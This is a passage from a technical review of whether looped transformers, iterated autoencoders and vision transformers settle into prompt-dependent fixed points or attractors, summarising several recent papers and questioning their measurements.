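where x is the prompt and z(r) includes the hidden states of all its tokens after r passes. Researchers can look for a fixed point by running more passes and can test whether it attracts by starting from different states.

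The prompt is part of the map, so each prompt can have its own fixed point. In the map x → 0.5x + 0.5e, for example, where e represents the prompt, every starting state approaches 2 when e = 2 and 10 when e = 10. Both maps satisfy Banach's condition, and displaced states return to their fixed point, yet the two fixed points are 8 apart. If the loop received e only at the start, the map would be x → 0.5x and the states for both prompts would approach zero.

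Huginn, which damped random noise where ordinary transformers amplified it, starts with a state of random noise and combines the current state with the embedded prompt on every pass. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) uses the same design and explains that the random start and repeated input together push the block toward a fixed point that depends on the prompt, rather than a computation that relies on a certain number of passes. Without the repeated input, the state can drift away from the prompt.

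Tokens in Huginn converge after different numbers of passes. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* counts a token as converged when its state changes by less than 2% at every later pass observed. Some tokens converged before others that came earlier in the text, and a token's position correlated only weakly with the number of passes it needed (rank correlation 0.14).

#### Which loops settle

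Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, compared four looped models on 256 maths problems. They measured the distance between the state at each pass and the state after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model all approached that final state rapidly, while Ouro kept drifting. The distance is zero at pass 128 by definition, even in a model that drifts, so the evidence for contraction is how early the distance levels off. Other outcomes, in which a token's state never settled, were rare.

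A loop can settle even though its layers keep changing the state. If the loop's output equals its input, the state after each layer is the same on every pass, but the states after different layers can be far apart. The state then follows the same closed circuit on each pass, as Blayney and colleagues saw in the converted Llama.

The repeated input appears to matter most. Blayney and colleagues tested randomly initialised 12-layer blocks with several kinds of normalisation. Most were stable with the repeated input, but none was stable without it. One unstable version, which used pre-norm layers, looked convergent by cosine similarity because the norm of its state grew so large that each update barely changed its direction.

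To explain the difference, they separate the part of a pass that carries the old state forward from the rest:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·e + R

Here e is the embedded prompt and R contains the attention and feed-forward updates. In a plain residual stream, A is the identity matrix, so the old state passes through unchanged. When the model combines the state with the prompt through a learned matrix, A can shrink the state. The largest eigenvalue of A, in absolute value, was 0.48 in the converted Llama and 0.52 in a converted OLMo-2. The actual rate of contraction also depends on R, which changes with the state. For example, if A multiplies a displacement by 0.5 and R adds 0.7 of the original displacement, the displacement grows by 20% per pass.

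A controlled experiment by Blayney and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained small Parcae models in which A multiplied the state by a single number ρ. The number of passes was sampled during training, up to 16, and the models were then run for up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the state's norm and the model's perplexity remained stable. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, and perplexity rose when the number of passes exceeded the trained range. An ordinary transformer carries its state forward as in the ρ = 1 case, so it lacks at least part of what makes the settling loops stable.

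#### Settling in the wrong place

Kolokolov's small looped models receive the input only once. Each of their six blocks runs several times before the next one starts. He trained them with different numbers of passes and measured how much each further pass turned the state, using one minus the cosine between successive states.

| Passes in training | Turn at pass 2 | Turn at pass 6 | Lowest loss | Loss at 6 passes |
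|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 2.919 | 3.749 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.017 | 0.002 | 2.909 | 2.926 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 2.916 | 2.921 |

In the model that always trained with two passes, the direction settled while the loss rose sharply. Kolokolov concludes that the state was approaching a direction from which the output layer had never learned to predict. Reaching a fixed point therefore does not guarantee a good prediction, and whether the model predicts well there depends on how it was trained.

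The state also grew by about 9% per pass in this model, and an update of a given size turns a larger state less. This growth explains only part of the settling. With updates of constant size, perpendicular to the state, the turning per pass would have roughly halved between pass 2 and pass 6 by this measure, but it fell more than sixfold.

Kolokolov calls the iteration a contraction because successive steps shrink by a roughly constant factor. This suggests that one path converges, but contraction requires two different states to approach each other, and he did not compare any pairs of states. He found that the steps shrank more uniformly when later passes reused the attention keys and values from the first pass. Attention can then only reweight a fixed set of vectors, whereas normally each token also responds to changes in the others.

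### Attractors from iterating an autoencoder

Researchers can also create a repeated map by feeding a network's output back into its input. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, did this with autoencoders, which compress an input into a short code and reconstruct it. Starting from a code z, they decoded it, encoded the result and repeated:

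z → E(D(z))

where D is the decoder and E the encoder. In an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, all codes initially led to one attractor. The number of attractors increased during training and levelled off together with the test error. In 30 autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers, the attractors of the most compressed models resembled individual training images, while models with longer codes generalised better and had less recognisable attractors.

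Fumero and colleagues argue that training tends to make such maps contract near the training data. An autoencoder has to reproduce its input through a narrow code, and weight decay limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. In a plain feed-forward network, the total stretch is at most the product of the layers' largest stretches, so small enough weights guarantee contraction. This reasoning does not carry over to a residual stream, because smaller weights in the update bring the Jacobian I + R closer to the identity, which leaves every difference unchanged.

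They also iterated two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-1.7B, feeding the final hidden states back in as embeddings 300 times. The changes became smaller and the states stayed bounded, which they regard as preliminary evidence. If the loop included the final normalisation, that alone would have kept the states bounded. Language models don't feed their final hidden states back this way when generating text, and a whole stack can contract even if its late layers expand. For example, if early layers reduce the difference between two states to a tenth and late layers enlarge it fivefold, the stack still halves it.

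### Directions and reused blocks in vision transformers

Jacobs and colleagues searched for attractors in vision transformers, where each layer has its own weights, as in an ordinary language model. Their main model, DINOv2 ViT-B, has 12 layers and represents an image as patch tokens, a class token that collects information about the whole image, and a few "registers", which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image.

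Because the norms of the states grow, Jacobs and colleagues compared only their directions. The cosine between a token's state and its own final state rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off near 1. The curve has to end at 1 because the final state is compared with itself, and dilution can flatten it. The angle by which the state turned at each layer is more informative. It was small for the registers and larger for the patches, but the class token turned sharply near the end. For 1,000 images from five classes, the averaged paths ended in compact regions, one for each class, but averaging hides how widely the images within a class were spread.

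When Jacobs and colleagues added a small displacement to a state, the state's direction bent back toward its original path on average. They then added the displacement at different layers and measured its effect on the final direction. If later layers merely passed the displacement on, the effect would be the same in every case. For patch tokens the effect varied, but the paper's text and a figure caption describe opposite trends. According to the caption, the effect is smaller when more layers remain, which would mean that the layers correct displacements. According to the text, it is smaller when the displacement is added later, which would mean that the layers amplify them.

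According to both the text and the caption, late displacements of the class token had a larger effect than early ones. By the same reasoning, the layers in between would have to correct part of an early displacement. The class token is the closest counterpart to the last token of a prompt, since the output depends on it, so this hints at contraction where it would matter most for language models. Jacobs and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to the class token gathering information from the whole image near the end of the network.

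Jacobs and colleagues also fitted a linear map to the average unit-length states from layer to layer. Its eigenvalues were just below 1 in absolute value, which they interpret as weak contraction. But vectors of fixed length cannot grow, so a fit to them is unlikely to produce eigenvalues far above 1 even if the layers stretch small differences between states.

#### Imitating twelve layers with three

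For their other main result, they divided the 12 layers into consecutive phases with similar states and trained one block to imitate each phase by running repeatedly. The blocks had to reproduce the states after every layer, starting from the image and using only their own earlier outputs. With three blocks, a linear classifier on the imitation identified 83.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.5% for the original. Two blocks reached 81.2%. The imitation did less well at labelling the parts of an image, where three blocks scored 43.0, below both the original (47.5) and a smaller DINOv2 model (44.6).

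The reuse seems to reflect, at least in part, how the original layers work, because swapping layers within a phase preserved the original model's accuracy, while swapping them between phases destroyed it. But each reused block received the number of the layer it had to imitate, so it was not strictly the same map each time. The layer number added only 2.5 percentage points in a test of the training method, so most of the imitation probably works without it.

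Reusing a block does not show that it contracts, because a block that doubled every difference between hidden states could also run seven times in a row. Even if the blocks do contract, the last of the three runs only twice, for layers 11 and 12, too few steps to tell whether it has an attractor. How easily reused blocks can imitate a network also depends on its training. Networks trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers, were easier to imitate, presumably because their layers had to become more interchangeable. Untrained networks were also easier to imitate than trained ones.

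If a language model reused its late layers in this way, researchers would therefore still need to test whether displaced states return. The converted Llama is the closest case, and its loop settles. But it receives the prompt again at every pass, unlike the late layers of an ordinary Llama.
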